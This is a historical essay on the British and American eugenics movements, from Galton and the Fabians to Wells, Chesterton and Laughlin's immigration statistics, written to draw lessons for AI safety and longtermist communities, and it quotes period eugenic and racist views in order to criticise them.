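# What the history of eugenics can teach AI safety and longtermist communities

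## Eugenics, technological futurism and the communities compared with them

Eugenics is the attempt to improve the inherited traits of a population by influencing who has children or which children are born. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883, and over the next fifty years supporters founded societies, taught university courses and got laws passed across much of Europe and the Americas. Most people now connect eugenics with Nazi Germany, which sterilised about 400,000 people under a eugenic law and went on to kill disabled people in institutions. But many of its earlier supporters were socialists, liberals, feminists and leading scientists, who saw it as a humane use of new knowledge. Some of them also wrote the first serious speculation about humanity's technological future.

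The question of how such people came to back such a programme now concerns several communities that also try to foresee and steer powerful technology, especially the people who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Some critics hold that these communities inherited eugenic ideas. A different worry is that intelligent people with good intentions made a terrible mistake once and could make a similar one again. Arguments about both claims often go wrong at the start, over what "eugenics" means and what kind of link is being alleged.

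### A humane science, as its supporters saw it

In *Eugenics*, a lecture to the Sociological Society in London, Galton (1904) defined the subject as the science of "all influences that improve the inborn qualities of a race". Natural selection improves a species by letting the less fit die. Galton proposed to reach the same end mainly through marriage and family size, so that people would do "providently, quickly, and kindly" what nature does "blindly, slowly, and ruthlessly". He thought eugenics should eventually enter the national conscience "like a new religion", but only after careful study, because over-zealous action would discredit it. His concern for kindness may well have been sincere, but his eugenics ranked people from the start. The lecture asked how to get "the useful classes" to have more than their share of children, and looked forward to a nation better equipped for its "vast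 imperial opportunities".

Positive eugenics encourages reproduction by people whom eugenicists judge superior, and negative eugenics discourages or prevents it among people they judge inferior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) gives American examples of both: families competed for prizes at county fairs, much as livestock did, and states sterilised people they considered unfit. The same organisation often wanted both. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the early successes of Britain's Eugenics Education Society included a tax rebate for parents, which helped the middle and professional classes afford children, and the Mental Deficiency Act of 1913, which allowed institutions to hold "feeble-minded" people indefinitely.

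By 1914 that society had more than 1,000 members, including doctors, politicians, lawyers, teachers, clergy and many women. American supporters of eugenics included the inventor Alexander Graham Bell and the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger. In *Eugenics and Progressive Thought*, the political theorist Freeden (1979) objected to equating eugenics with racism or extreme conservatism, and treated it as one of the paths British social reformers explored. Freeden also considered it a minor movement that never gained much influence or circulation, so the range of its supporters is not evidence of a mass movement.

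Supporters of eugenics could have heard serious objections at the time, including from some progressives. The Catholic Church objected to sterilisation because it held procreation sacred, Britain's Labour Party feared that eugenics would target the working class, and liberal individualists defended personal autonomy. The essay *genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, from the Berkeley Genomics Project, lists these objections, drawing on the historian Diane Paul.

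Laws followed fastest in the United States. By the mid-1930s, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, more than thirty states had compulsory sterilisation laws. The main dates are these:

| Year | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1883 | Galton coins the word "eugenics" | Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science |
| 1907 | Supporters found the Eugenics Education Society in London | Aylward and colleagues |
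| 1907 | Indiana enacts the first effective American sterilisation law | Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science |
| 1912 | London hosts the First International Eugenics Congress | Aylward and colleagues |
| 1924 | The United States ties immigration quotas to the 1890 census, cutting entry from southern and eastern Europe | Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science |
| 1927 | The US Supreme Court upholds compulsory eugenic sterilisation | Aylward and colleagues |
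| 1929 | Europe's first sterilisation laws take effect, in Denmark and the Swiss canton of Vaud | Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science |
| 1931 | The British Parliament rejects a sterilisation bill | Aylward and colleagues |
| 1933 | Germany passes its sterilisation law | Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science |
| 1939 | Germany begins Action T4, the killing of disabled people | Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science |
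| After 1945 | Eugenics societies change their names and temper their aims | Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy |
| Late 1970s | Involuntary eugenic sterilisation officially ends in the United States | Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy |

Germany passed its sterilization law 26 years after Indiana did. Nazism explains the connotations the word "eugenics" has now, but not why eugenics attracted support in democracies a generation earlier. The practices also continued after the war, as the American date shows.

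### What counts as eugenics

Scholars still disagree about what "eugenics" covers. *"Eugenics talk" and the language of bioethics* (Wilkinson, 2008) starts from a core meaning that most would accept, the attempt to improve the human gene pool, and describes a dispute over whether to narrow it. Some would reserve the word for state coercion, and others for enhancement, leaving out the avoidance of disease. Still others build wrongness into the meaning, so that calling something eugenics already condemns it.

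Veit, Anomaly and colleagues, including the philosopher Peter Singer, take a broad view of what counts as eugenics in *Can 'eugenics' be defended?* (2021). They conclude that anyone who thinks prenatal testing is justifiable is a eugenicist, and they complain that people often use the label instead of making an argument. *You're probably a eugenicist*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also applies the label to people who want sperm banks to screen donors or who think close relatives should not have children together.

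The philosopher Wilson (2021), in *Eugenics offended*, calls the claim about prenatal testing simply false. Wilson takes eugenics to be an attempt to change the balance of desirable and undesirable traits in a population from one generation to the next. A woman may want a prenatal test for her own health, or to plan her family, without any such aim. Eugenicists also used methods that enhanced nobody's genes, such as limiting immigration and removing children from their parents.

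*genomic emancipation contra eugenics* draws the boundary of eugenics at the belief that one standard of good traits should apply to everyone's children. The essay gives a counterexample to the view that coercion is the whole problem. If a government paid light-skinned people to have more children, it would force nobody and prevent no births, but the policy would still be an ugly kind of eugenics.

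People on all sides tend to choose the definition of eugenics that helps their case. The Berkeley essay promotes reprogenetics, the technologies that affect which genes a future child receives, and its definition excludes parents' free choices. Veit and colleagues defend genetic enhancement, and their broad definition makes enhancement look like an extension of what nearly everyone accepts. Critics of reproductive technology can use an equally broad definition to the opposite effect. One campaigner told Wilkinson that the campaign used the word "eugenics" whenever it could, partly because of its "nasty connotations".

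The choice of definition matters for any comparison with a present-day community. The broad definition covers most pregnant women in Western countries, so finding eugenicists in a community means almost nothing, whereas the same finding would be serious on Wilson's definition. The population-level sense also fits the history better, since Galton, the sterilisation laws and the immigration quotas all aimed at the make-up of a nation. Philosophers have a separate name, liberal eugenics, for the view that parents, not the state, may choose their children's genetic traits.

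That separation does not always hold. The philosopher Julian Savulescu first argued that parents have a moral duty, which the state should not enforce, to select the child with the best prospects. Later, he and Ingmar Persson argued that society should fund research into genetic and other biological ways to make people more cooperative and less aggressive, because climate change and weapons of mass destruction threaten everyone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the aim has moved from the good of the child towards solving social problems. Once someone wants a certain kind of child for the sake of the world, parents' freedom to choose no longer settles whether the project is eugenic in Wilson's sense.

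### Technological futurism

Technological futurism is writing and organising around the belief that science will transform human life and that people should foresee and steer the change. The novelist H. G. Wells made an early case for it in a 1902 lecture at the Royal Institution in London. In *The Discovery of the Future*, Wells (1913) contrasted a "legal" type of mind, which takes its rules from the past, with a "creative" type, which judges present things by what will come of them. He suggested that people could gain a "working knowledge of things in the future" with the kind of discipline scientists had used to reconstruct animals that no human ever saw. He argued that people had once thought the time before written records was unknowable, just as most people thought the future was. He also applied the contrast to morals, saying that the creative mind breaks an old promise without hesitation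 if it stands in the way of a better future.

The historian Bowler, in *A History of the Future*, borrows the 1950s word "futurology" for this kind of work. Its writers picked a plausible invention and asked what it would do to society. The scientists J. B. S. Haldane, whose *Daedalus* appeared in 1924, and J. D. Bernal, who wrote *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, were among the best known. Wells shared their hopes and fears. He believed that science could improve the world but worried that a badly run society would turn it to disaster.

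Futurism and eugenics were distinct, though they shared some people, including Haldane, and both promised to plan the future rather than leave it to chance. Haldane's *Daedalus* was part of To-Day and To-Morrow, a series of short books that reached 110 volumes by 1931. According to the University of Birmingham's *Behind the FUTURES series*, most of the contributors were progressives who favoured a world state and were sceptical of eugenics. If that is right, bold thinking about the technological future did not by itself make people eugenicists, and any explanation of why some futurists took up eugenics must also account for those who did not.

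### The present-day communities

The AI safety community includes the researchers, funders and advocates who work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, and the forums they use. Some test AI systems for dangerous abilities, some look for ways to make them behave as intended, and some press for laws and standards. They work in universities, charities, government institutes and the companies that build the systems.

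Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The usual argument is that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so if their lives matter as much as ours and present choices can affect them, avoiding existential risks is very important. These are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future value. Many longtermists rank advanced AI among the greatest of these risks.

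Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good. Many effective altruists are longtermists, but others donate to malaria prevention or campaign against factory farming, and some reject longtermism. The rationalist community, centered on the website LessWrong and related blogs and events, is devoted to better reasoning. It took up the dangers of AI early, largely because Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong in 2009, had been writing about them for years.

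These groups share members, donors and meeting places, but not a creed. A computer scientist can test whether a chatbot will help someone make a nerve agent without having any opinion about the far future, and many AI safety researchers are neither longtermists nor effective altruists nor rationalists. What is true of LessWrong is therefore not necessarily true of AI safety, or even of LessWrong's readers. *You're probably a eugenicist*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, embraces the label, while *genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, posted on LessWrong, rejects it and looks for ways to keep the old abuses from returning. Neither essay represents the views of its forum as a whole.

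### Capture, and three possible links

Some suspect that these communities could suffer ideological capture, in which a community gradually adopts an outside doctrine that then shapes its aims, without its members having examined and chosen it. William Bateson, who co-founded Britain's Genetical Society in 1919, feared something like this. He sympathised with eugenics but never joined the Eugenics Education Society. In a 1921 lecture to its members, he compared alliances between pure and applied science to those of spiders, in which the fertilising partner "is apt to be absorbed". In 1927, a year after Bateson's death, the eugenicists wrote to the Genetical Society's members asking for their support. Aylward and colleagues found that four joined within about a month, including Edith Rebecca Saunders, the other co-founder.

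To explain support for eugenics as capture, one needs evidence that members did not choose the doctrine, and many supporters plainly did. Four recruits are too few to show that a society was captured, and people who answered a letter had some chance to think about it before replying. The phrase "ideological affinity" in Freeden's subtitle suggests a rival explanation, that progressives took up eugenics because it suited what they already believed.

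A present-day community could be connected to eugenics by descent, association or resemblance. Descent means inherited ideas. Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to exceed present human biological limits, would be an example if they took that aim from the biologist Julian Huxley, a member of the Eugenics Society. Association means shared people or money, as when a writer who defends claims of inherited racial differences in intelligence speaks at a conference that AI safety researchers attend. Resemblance means similar institutions or habits of thought. For example, a small group of experts, sure that they have seen a danger the public has missed, might try to steer policy without consulting the people affected.

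Each of these needs its own evidence. Showing descent requires texts and a record of who read whom, and even then people may have come to use the idea for a different purpose. Sanger and her British counterpart Marie Stopes promoted birth control partly for eugenic reasons, which few people who use contraception today share. The evidence for association is membership lists, grants and speaker programmes, which are a poor guide to belief. A conference guest may have come for a different talk. Bateson would be missing from the eugenicists' membership roll, although in his 1909 textbook he looked forward to societies applying genetics to their own populations.

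It is easy to allege that one movement resembles another, because two movements can be alike without any contact between them. But the allegation needs a comparison group. Confident experts with a neglected cause also campaigned for clean water and vaccination, and a trait that eugenicists shared with most reformers cannot explain what was wrong with eugenics.

The best-known accusation against longtermism is mainly that it descends from eugenics. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace seven ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, back to eugenics and call them TESCREAL. Establishing whether this ancestry is real would not show whether longtermists or AI safety researchers have the eugenicists' habits.

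## British statisticians, Fabians and H. G. Wells, 1883–1927

Eugenics was a research subject in Britain decades before it was a campaign. Galton was studying the inheritance of talent in the 1860s, and the Eugenics Education Society was founded in 1907. In between, he and the mathematician Karl Pearson developed statistical methods that scientists in nearly every field still use. That achievement gave their opinions about human breeding more weight than the evidence justified.

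### From eminent judges to regression

In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Galton tried to show that ability runs in families. He treated about one Englishman in 4,000 as eminent, a proportion he took from a biographical reference work. As the statistician Jiadong Mao recounts in *How statistical is eugenics?* (2026), Galton then looked at 286 judges and found that more than 100 had at least one eminent relative. Close relatives were eminent more often than distant ones, with 36 per cent of sons qualifying compared with about 4.5 per cent of uncles.

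Judges' sons also had money, good schools and useful connections. Galton knew this and gave three reasons for discounting these advantages. He argued that able men overcome social obstacles, that America had fewer class barriers and more educated people but no greater number of eminent ones, and that men who received every advantage, such as those whom popes adopted, often achieved nothing lasting. Mao calls these arguments wrong, or at best radically incomplete, but not stupid. The first has an obvious flaw, because an able man who failed to overcome his obstacles would not appear in a biographical dictionary.

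Regression came out of a puzzle about why variation doesn't keep growing from one generation to the next. Suppose a child's height differs from the average by a fraction b of the parent's difference, plus random scatter. If V is the variance (a measure of spread) among the parents and s² is the variance of the scatter, the variance among the children is b²V + s². When b is 1, the variance grows by s² every generation without limit, which does not happen in real populations. When b is less than 1, the variance settles at s²/(1 − b²).

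This version has only one parent, whereas Galton used the average height of both. He tabulated more than 900 pairs of parental and child heights and found a slope of about two-thirds. If a couple were three inches taller than average, their children would typically be about two inches taller than average. Galton called this shift towards the average "regression". Pearson later formalised the mathematics and developed the correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two quantities vary together on a scale from −1 to 1.

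Mao writes that many of the basic tools of statistics came from attempts to make eugenic arguments credible. That claim is a little too strong for correlation, because Galton's 1888 paper on it compared measurements such as height and forearm length in the same people. But heredity interested Galton for decades, and he wanted to understand it in order to improve the human stock. The tools work equally well for people who don't share that aim.

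However, a correlation between parents and children measures how alike they are without explaining why. The zoologist W. F. R. Weldon saw this as a strength when he defended Galton's methods in 1904, saying that it was no part of statistics to account for anything. But whether a eugenic policy works depends on the cause. If the children of clever parents do well mainly because of books and good meals, choosing who has children will achieve little.

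Galton and Pearson both made claims that went well beyond their data. Galton came to believe that the slope he had found for height would also hold for exam marks, artistic ability and moral character. Pearson set out his principles in a book that a contemporary review, *The Groundwork of Eugenics* (1909), quotes at length. He insisted that scientists must measure the relative weight of nature and nurture rather than assume it, but he also declared that nature dominates and that people inherit all human qualities "in a marked and probably equal degree".

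### The objections Galton heard in 1904

Several people raised these difficulties with Galton in person. In the discussion printed with his 1904 lecture, the physician Robert Hutchison thought the country's children were "not so very bad" as raw material and mainly needed feeding. The liberal sociologist L. T. Hobhouse asked whether changing people's surroundings or their stock carried less risk of harm, and answered that reformers had long experience of changing surroundings but almost none of changing stock. Benjamin Kidd, a writer on social evolution, recalled that Galton had once ranked the intellect of "lower races" far below that of Europeans. Kidd had challenged the data, and he remarked that it would have been awkward if anyone had acted on the conclusion.

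The most practical warning came from W. Leslie Mackenzie, a public health doctor. He said that while people believed tuberculosis was hereditary, patients had little motive to seek a cure, and that the worldwide effort against the disease began only once that belief had weakened. A mistaken theory of heredity had therefore already caused deaths without any eugenic law.

Galton told the meeting that he had been "extremely unhappy" at the quality of the debate, and that some speakers did not know the facts and should not have spoken. He had a point about some of them. One doctor had claimed that nobody can predict anything about children from their parents, which Galton's own height data disproved. But Hobhouse and Kidd had made no such mistake when they asked how much anyone should do on the basis of uncertain knowledge. Galton said that he attached no importance to Kidd's points, though he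 answered one of them. Kidd had used bees to show that a successful society need not consist of perfect individuals, and Galton replied that each kind of bee would have selected the best of its own kind. He did not take up the question of uncertainty, although his own lecture had warned against acting too hastily and he could have agreed with much of what Hobhouse and Kidd said.

### A society in search of geneticists

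The founders of the Eugenics Education Society wanted to spread eugenic ideas and influence legislation. By 1914 it had at least 1,000 members, which made it respectable, but Aylward and colleagues explain that its leaders also thought they needed the public backing of experts in heredity. Those experts were split into two feuding camps. The biometricians followed Galton and Pearson and relied on statistics. The Mendelians, led by William Bateson, followed Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas and held that parents pass on separate factors, each either whole or not at all.

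The quarrel was about the basis of Galton's theory. His "law of ancestral heredity" treated each ancestor as contributing a fixed share to a descendant. In a 1914 address in Melbourne (reproduced in Queen's University's *Bateson's Addresses*), Bateson compared that mistake to how a dog breeder he knew illustrated pedigrees, by pouring coloured liquids from one bottle into another. He said that inheritance works by sorting, and that a parent cannot pass on a factor he or she never received.

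Eugenics did not suffer when Bateson, the leading geneticist, rejected Galton's account of inheritance, because the Mendelians could supply a new justification for the same programme. Near the end of his 1905 textbook, *Mendelism*, Bateson's younger ally Reginald Punnett wrote that "Education is to man what manure is to the pea." He meant that schooling helps the person who receives it but not their descendants. In 1910 the Society's president, the barrister Montague Crackanthorpe, urged the Mendelians and the biometricians to see that eugenics needed them both.

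Two years later the Society held the First International Eugenics Congress in London. Arthur Balfour, the former prime minister, welcomed the delegates and called the study of eugenics one of the most pressing necessities of the day. Punnett told them that "feeble-mindedness" followed Mendel's rules strictly and that society could hope to eliminate it by segregating the people who had it. Pearson stayed away. According to *The International Eugenic Conference* (1912), a short report from that December, he thought the questions on the programme still belonged in the laboratory. The report agreed that the delegates lacked the data for a definite platform and advised patience before legislation, partly because bad laws might slow the movement.

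Parliament passed the Mental Deficiency Act the following year. It set loose criteria for whom the authorities could detain. An unmarried woman who was on poor relief when she gave birth could come under the Act if doctors judged her "defective". The Act did not permit sterilisation, which some eugenic lobbyists had wanted.

The Society also helped the early career of Ronald Fisher, who became one of the most important statisticians of the century and had been a founder member of the Cambridge University Eugenics Society as a student. While Fisher was a schoolteacher during the First World War, Leonard Darwin, a son of Charles and president of the Society, secured him £100 a year and his train fares in exchange for about a quarter of his working time. Aylward and colleagues report that Fisher wrote his 1918 paper, which reconciled Mendel's factors with the biometricians' correlations, at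 the Society's offices. He continued to summarise new genetics research for the Society's journal after he found a full-time post.

Fisher's case is harder than Galton's because his mathematics was much better. His book *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930) helped to found population genetics, and its last five chapters concern the decline of civilisations. Mao, drawing on Aylward's study of a 1919 manuscript, says Fisher drafted those chapters first. Fisher showed that family sizes varied about ten times as much as chance alone would produce, and that professional families were having fewer children than labourers' families. Both findings were sound, but he then equated professional success with genetic worth and treated the tendency to have large families as mainly genetic, although families also pass on customs. A reader who could follow the calculations might easily miss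 how much his argument depended on those two assumptions.

### Bateson's refusal, and the letter of 1927

The eugenicists wanted Bateson's support more than any other expert's, and they had reason to think they could get it. In his written comment on Galton's 1904 lecture, he said that everyone would sympathise with its aims. In his 1914 address, he said that historians and statesmen could not understand or govern human beings without a knowledge of heredity. In 1919, the year he helped to found the Genetical Society, the Eugenics Education Society invited him to give the Galton Lecture.

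He eventually gave it in 1921, under the title "Common-sense in Racial Problems", according to the contents of *William Bateson, Naturalist*. He began by telling his hosts why he had never joined them. The eugenicist and the geneticist, he said, would work best "without organic connexion" because their aims differed. Eugenics aimed to better the human race, which he considered a noble purpose, while genetics was a problem "of pure physiology". With his remark about spiders, whose fertilising partner may be eaten, he was warning about what happens to pure science in such a partnership. He had argued in 1911 that scientists should be free to pursue knowledge without having to prove its practical value, and that without this freedom applied work would have nothing sound to apply.

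So Bateson refused for the sake of genetics. He did not argue that eugenicists had misjudged the people they wanted to detain, or that the state had no right to interfere with them. Genetics was also less separate from eugenics than his lecture suggested. Balfour, president of the Genetical Society from 1919 to 1930, had been an honorary member of the eugenicists' society since 1913, and his successor, Punnett, had joined that society in 1912.

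Bateson died in February 1926. That year Leonard Darwin began drafting a bill to legalise the sterilisation of people classed as mentally unfit, which Parliament rejected in 1931. The Eugenics Society, which had by then dropped "Education" from its name, needed geneticists to vouch for it. In February 1927 members of the Genetical Society received a circular letter signed by Fisher, the biologists Julian Huxley and Alexander Carr-Saunders, the embryologist Ernest MacBride and the physician C. J. Bond. All five belonged to both societies. They argued that politicians and doctors would never appreciate the importance of heredity unless biologists supported and worked with the eugenicists.

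The letter gained four recruits, including Bateson's co-founder Saunders. Aylward and colleagues link this modest success to Bateson's death, after which he could no longer discourage people from joining. That is plausible, but the new bill also gave the eugenicists a stronger reason to recruit in 1927 than they had had in 1921, and it came so close to his death that it is hard to say how much each mattered. It seems clear that the distance between the two groups had depended heavily on the opinion of one respected man, which many of his colleagues had never shared.

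### Wells, from motorways to people who "have to go"

H. G. Wells, a novelist with training in biology, came to eugenics through forecasting. According to Wikipedia's *Futures studies*, the historian W. Warren Wagar considered him the founder of future studies. The book that earned him the title, *Anticipations*, first appeared as a magazine serial in 1901. Wells (1902) avoided fiction in the book because he thought it tempted forecasters into satire, and offered a sincere guess at how the new century would go.

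He started with transport because the growth of cities and the outcome of wars depended on it, while its own development depended comparatively little on politics. He reasoned that railways, which had inherited their narrow gauge from horse carts, could not go much faster without being completely rebuilt, so motor vehicles would compete with them. He expected lorries, buses, and private cars that could cover 300 miles in a day. Decades before Britain had motorways, he described roads much like them. Vehicle owners would want special roads, very wide and surfaced with good asphalt or, more probably, some quite new material, with opposing traffic kept apart and bridges where routes crossed.

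The last chapter turns to people and uses a different method. Wells imagined a "New Republic", a world state of capable and rational men who would run human affairs before the century ended, and tried to work out their morals. He said Thomas Malthus had proved that no plan for a better society could succeed unless it dealt with population growth. He also held that Darwin's theory had destroyed the belief in human equality. Wells concluded that whole masses of people were "inferior in their claim upon the future". The rulers of the New Republic would therefore encourage the births of fine and efficient people and check those of "base and servile types".

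Many reformers favoured some of the methods Wells predicted, such as spreading knowledge of birth control and clearing slums. Others were horrifying. People with transmissible diseases or mental disorders, and drunkards, would live only "on sufferance" and on condition that they had no children. Wells saw no reason to think that the rulers would hesitate to kill those who broke this condition, and he expected them to use an opiate to make the killing painless.

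Wells sounded liberal on race at first. The New Republic would not deal with races "as races at all", and it would admit anyone, of any colour, who proved efficient. He rejected special measures against Jews, though he insulted them at some length. Then he asked about the "swarms" of black, brown, yellow and "dirty-white" people who would not meet the standard, and answered that they would "have to go", by which he meant die out. Applying the same test to everyone did not protect these people, because he had decided earlier in the chapter that a vast proportion of the black and brown races would fail it.

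*Anticipations* was more than a forecast, although a defender could point out that Wells nearly always wrote about what "they" would do, and said he did not see how they could think otherwise on their principles. Where the future depends on what powerful people decide, a forecaster has to choose their values, and Wells chose ones he mostly admired. He could infer motor roads from the limits of railways, but he described no trend that pointed to a ruling class that killed the unfit. His preface in *Mankind in the Making* presents *Anticipations* as part of a general theory of "social and political conduct".

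Wells was in some ways the sharpest critic at Galton's 1904 lecture. He said that judges' sons might succeed because they knew how to get on in the profession, and that many criminals were probably brighter and bolder than the average respectable person. He also argued that health was not a single quality, since two healthy people could have sickly children and two delicate people could balance each other's weaknesses. He concluded that choosing the best people for breeding would always be impossible, but he still thought the human stock could improve through "the sterilization of failures".

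He soon softened some of this. In *A Modern Utopia* (1905) he confined killing to severely deformed or diseased newborns, and sent incurable offenders to islands instead. His view of sterilisation changed much more slowly. *The Science of Life*, the popular biology he wrote with Julian Huxley and his son G. P. Wells around 1930, mentions 6,000 operations in California and adds that "it would be difficult to find fault with the results". The three men saw a pressing need for such measures in Britain, where an official report had found that the number of "defectives" doubled between 1906 and 1927 while the population grew by 14 per cent. Such a fast rise, in about one generation, suggests that officials had become better at finding such people or readier to apply the label.

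Wells's real break came with the Second World War, when he called for a public debate on a declaration of human rights. The *Daily Herald* gave the debate a page a day for a month, according to the New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2000). A committee under John Sankey, a former Lord Chancellor, worked on the text, which Penguin published in 1940 as *The Rights of Man; or, What Are We Fighting For?* The declaration entitled everyone, without distinction of race or colour, to food and medical care. It also forbade sterilising anyone without their "own deliberate consent, freely given".

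This contradicts *Anticipations* on the main points, since nobody now lives on sufferance or has to prove efficient in order to be fed. But the clause on sterilisation rules out compulsion without rejecting the eugenic purpose. The British Eugenics Society, which had campaigned for voluntary sterilisation, could have accepted the wording while arguing about what counted as consent from someone in an institution.

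### Why the Fabians found it congenial

Wells belonged for some years to the Fabian Society, whose members hoped to reach socialism gradually, through legislation and expert administration. After 1900 many of them took up the cause of "national efficiency". The army had rejected large numbers of volunteers for the Boer War as physically unfit, and politicians of several parties worried that Britain could not compete with Germany. To people who saw the health of workers and soldiers as a national resource, it seemed natural to plan for the next generation as well.

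In a 1907 tract on the falling birth rate, Sidney Webb, the Fabians' leading expert on social policy, warned that the nation would deteriorate because thrifty and prudent couples were limiting their families while Irish Catholics, Jewish immigrants and casual labourers were not. He wanted the state to make it easier for the first group to afford children. In 1910 he wrote in the *Eugenics Review* that no consistent eugenicist could believe in leaving things alone, and that a eugenicist must "interfere, interfere, interfere!"

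The playwright George Bernard Shaw, another Fabian, went further. In his contribution to the 1904 discussion, he wrote that only "a eugenic religion" could save civilisation, and that people who had never met should be free to have children together for the good of the race, without marriage or disgrace. Galton found him a risky ally and, in a letter quoted by Freeden, hoped that Shaw would control himself at a forthcoming lecture to the Eugenics Education Society. Shaw did not, and newspapers ran headlines about free love and lethal chambers.

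Freeden looks for the "fundamental affinities" between the left and eugenic thinking, and Webb is the clearest example. He already believed that society had an interest in how individuals lived, that experts could identify that interest, and that the state should act on their advice. Eugenics applied these beliefs to births. Eugenics could also seem like an extension of ordinary kindness. In the version of his 1904 lecture printed in *Sociological Papers*, Galton compared the duty to improve the race with the duty to help neighbours in misfortune.

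Freeden also cautions that "race" in these writings often meant a community with a shared culture rather than a closed biological group, but this does little to excuse Webb's remarks about the Irish and the Jews.

Progressives' affinity with eugenics explains why it attracted them better than it explains which of them accepted it. Hobhouse also wanted an active state, but he thought reformers should start with wages, housing and schools because they knew how to improve those. Many progressives and many eugenicists wanted the state to pay family allowances, but they could disagree about how to distribute the money. Fisher proposed allowances in proportion to the parents' earnings, so a barrister would receive far more per child than a docker. A socialist could support planning for the next generation and still find Fisher's proposal absurd. They disagreed about whether the poor were poor because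 of their heredity, and a belief in planning did not settle that question.

### Chesterton's objections

The writer G. K. Chesterton published *Eugenics and Other Evils* in 1922, but he had written most of it before the First World War, while Parliament was debating the Mental Deficiency Act. Chesterton, who was not a scientist, asked who would have the power to decide, and over whom, but did not try to refute the eugenicists' genetics.

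Chesterton pointed out that the law had always allowed the confinement of lunatics, but only as rare exceptions whom almost anyone could recognise. The term "feeble-minded" had no such limits, so officials could apply it to any labourer or tramp who was sulky, shy or odd. He thought doctors were the wrong people to draw the line, because a doctor is an expert on particular diseases and can advise a patient who wants to get rid of one, but nobody is an expert on what a healthy human being should be like in general. Giving doctors that authority, he argued, would turn science into something like an established church, with the police to enforce its doctrines.

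He also had a theory about motives. In his account, employers had kept wages so low that the poor became weak and sickly, and were now alarmed at the quality of their workforce. He thought that rather than pay more, they proposed to control whom the poor married and how many children they had. This theory does not fit the Fabians well, since Webb spent much of his career campaigning for a minimum standard of wages and working conditions. It fits the Act better, because the people whom officials detained were mostly poor, while a rich family could look after an odd or slow relative at home.

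Chesterton credited Wells with the argument about health. Wells had said in *Mankind in the Making*, and had told Galton, that health is a balance of qualities and that nobody knows how to breed for it. Chesterton thought Wells deserved a medal as the eugenist who had destroyed eugenics, but Wells himself had not concluded that the argument destroyed it. He used it against choosing the best parents, and still believed that someone could reliably pick out the worst.

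## American experts, foundations and compulsory sterilisation

Chesterton had asked who would decide which people were unfit. In the United States, a fairly small group of scientists, asylum superintendents and judges decided. Rich donors paid for much of the evidence the group relied on.

The central figure was Charles Davenport, a zoologist who had taught at Harvard and Chicago. From 1904 the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a research body endowed by the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, funded his Station for Experimental Evolution at Cold Spring Harbor, on Long Island. Davenport also persuaded Mary Harriman, a railroad magnate's widow, to pay for an office to study human heredity. The Eugenics Record Office opened in October 1910 with Harry Laughlin, a former teacher, in charge. Harriman gave it more than $500,000 over about eight years. In 1918 she transferred it to the Carnegie Institution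 with an endowment of $500,000, according to an internal history, DNALC's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office (2)*.

John D. Rockefeller also contributed, according to The New York Times' *Harriman philanthropy to have a board of scientific directors*. The new board included Alexander Graham Bell, the pathologist William Welch and the Yale economist Irving Fisher. One of its stated aims was to study how best to restrict "the strains that produce the defective and delinquent classes". In setting this aim, the board assumed that such strains existed before the Office had done much to find out.

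### How the Office collected its evidence

Students came to Cold Spring Harbor each summer to learn how to interview families, take medical histories and draw pedigrees. The Office trained 258 fieldworkers between 1910 and 1924. Most were women, and many had some scientific or medical education. Micklos's *Eugenics Research Methods* describes two other sources of data: questionnaires that families filled in themselves, and surveys that the heads of asylums, prisons and orphanages completed.

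The researchers wanted to match each human trait to one of Mendel's patterns. A recessive trait appears only in people who inherit two copies of a gene variant, one from each parent. If two people with one copy each have children, about a quarter of the children will show the trait. Testing for this pattern requires identifying who has the trait, which is easy for albinism but not for "feeblemindedness", a word with no agreed meaning.

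Researchers also tended to assume what they were trying to prove. Allen (2011), in *Eugenics and Modern Biology*, explains that when researchers considered a child of two apparently normal parents feebleminded, they assumed both parents were carriers. They then searched the family's history for other cases and often read feeblemindedness into whatever descriptions they could find, so almost any family could seem to confirm that the trait was inherited.

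A 1916 study by the fieldworker Anna Wendt Finlayson of the Dacks, a poor family of Irish descent in Pennsylvania, shows how weak the descriptions could be. William Dack had been dead for almost fifty years, but a few old settlers remembered him as a "peculiar, silly old fellow" who drank and stole sheep. Finlayson met James Dack, whom neighbours called "Rotten Jimmy" because of the ulcers on his legs, and decided from his conversation that he had a child's mind. Researchers turned notes like these into symbols on pedigree charts that looked much like charts of coat colour in guinea pigs.

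Better interviews would not have separated heredity from upbringing, a problem Galton had already faced in his study of judges. In 1916 Davenport published pedigrees as evidence that pellagra was inherited, but the disease is caused by a lack of niacin in the diet. Three years later he attributed the careers of naval families to a recessive gene for love of the sea.

### Laughlin's figures for Congress

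Laughlin took the Office's work to Washington, where the House committee on immigration made him its expert on eugenics. For one study, he asked prison superintendents in 1921 to list their inmates by nationality. He divided each nationality's share of the prisoners by its share of the general population, so a result of 1 meant that a group had as many prisoners as expected for its size. Northern Europeans scored 1 or below, and southern and eastern Europeans scored well above 1. Laughlin took this as evidence of an inherited tendency to crime.

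But his population figures came from the 1910 census, and many southern and eastern Europeans had arrived since then. Suppose a group had grown from 1 to 2 per cent of the population and supplied 2 per cent of the prisoners. Laughlin's method would give it a score of 2 instead of its true score of 1. He knew about the problem and argued that immigrants take time to get into prison. That might justify a small correction, but he was counting recent arrivals among the prisoners while leaving them out of the population.

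Joseph Gilman, a professor of business at the University of Pittsburgh, published these objections and others in 1924. Prisons held twelve times as many men as women, and men usually emigrated before their families, so immigrant groups would have had more prisoners even if they were no more criminal. Prisons in the northeast, where immigrants were concentrated, had also answered Laughlin's questionnaire more often than prisons elsewhere.

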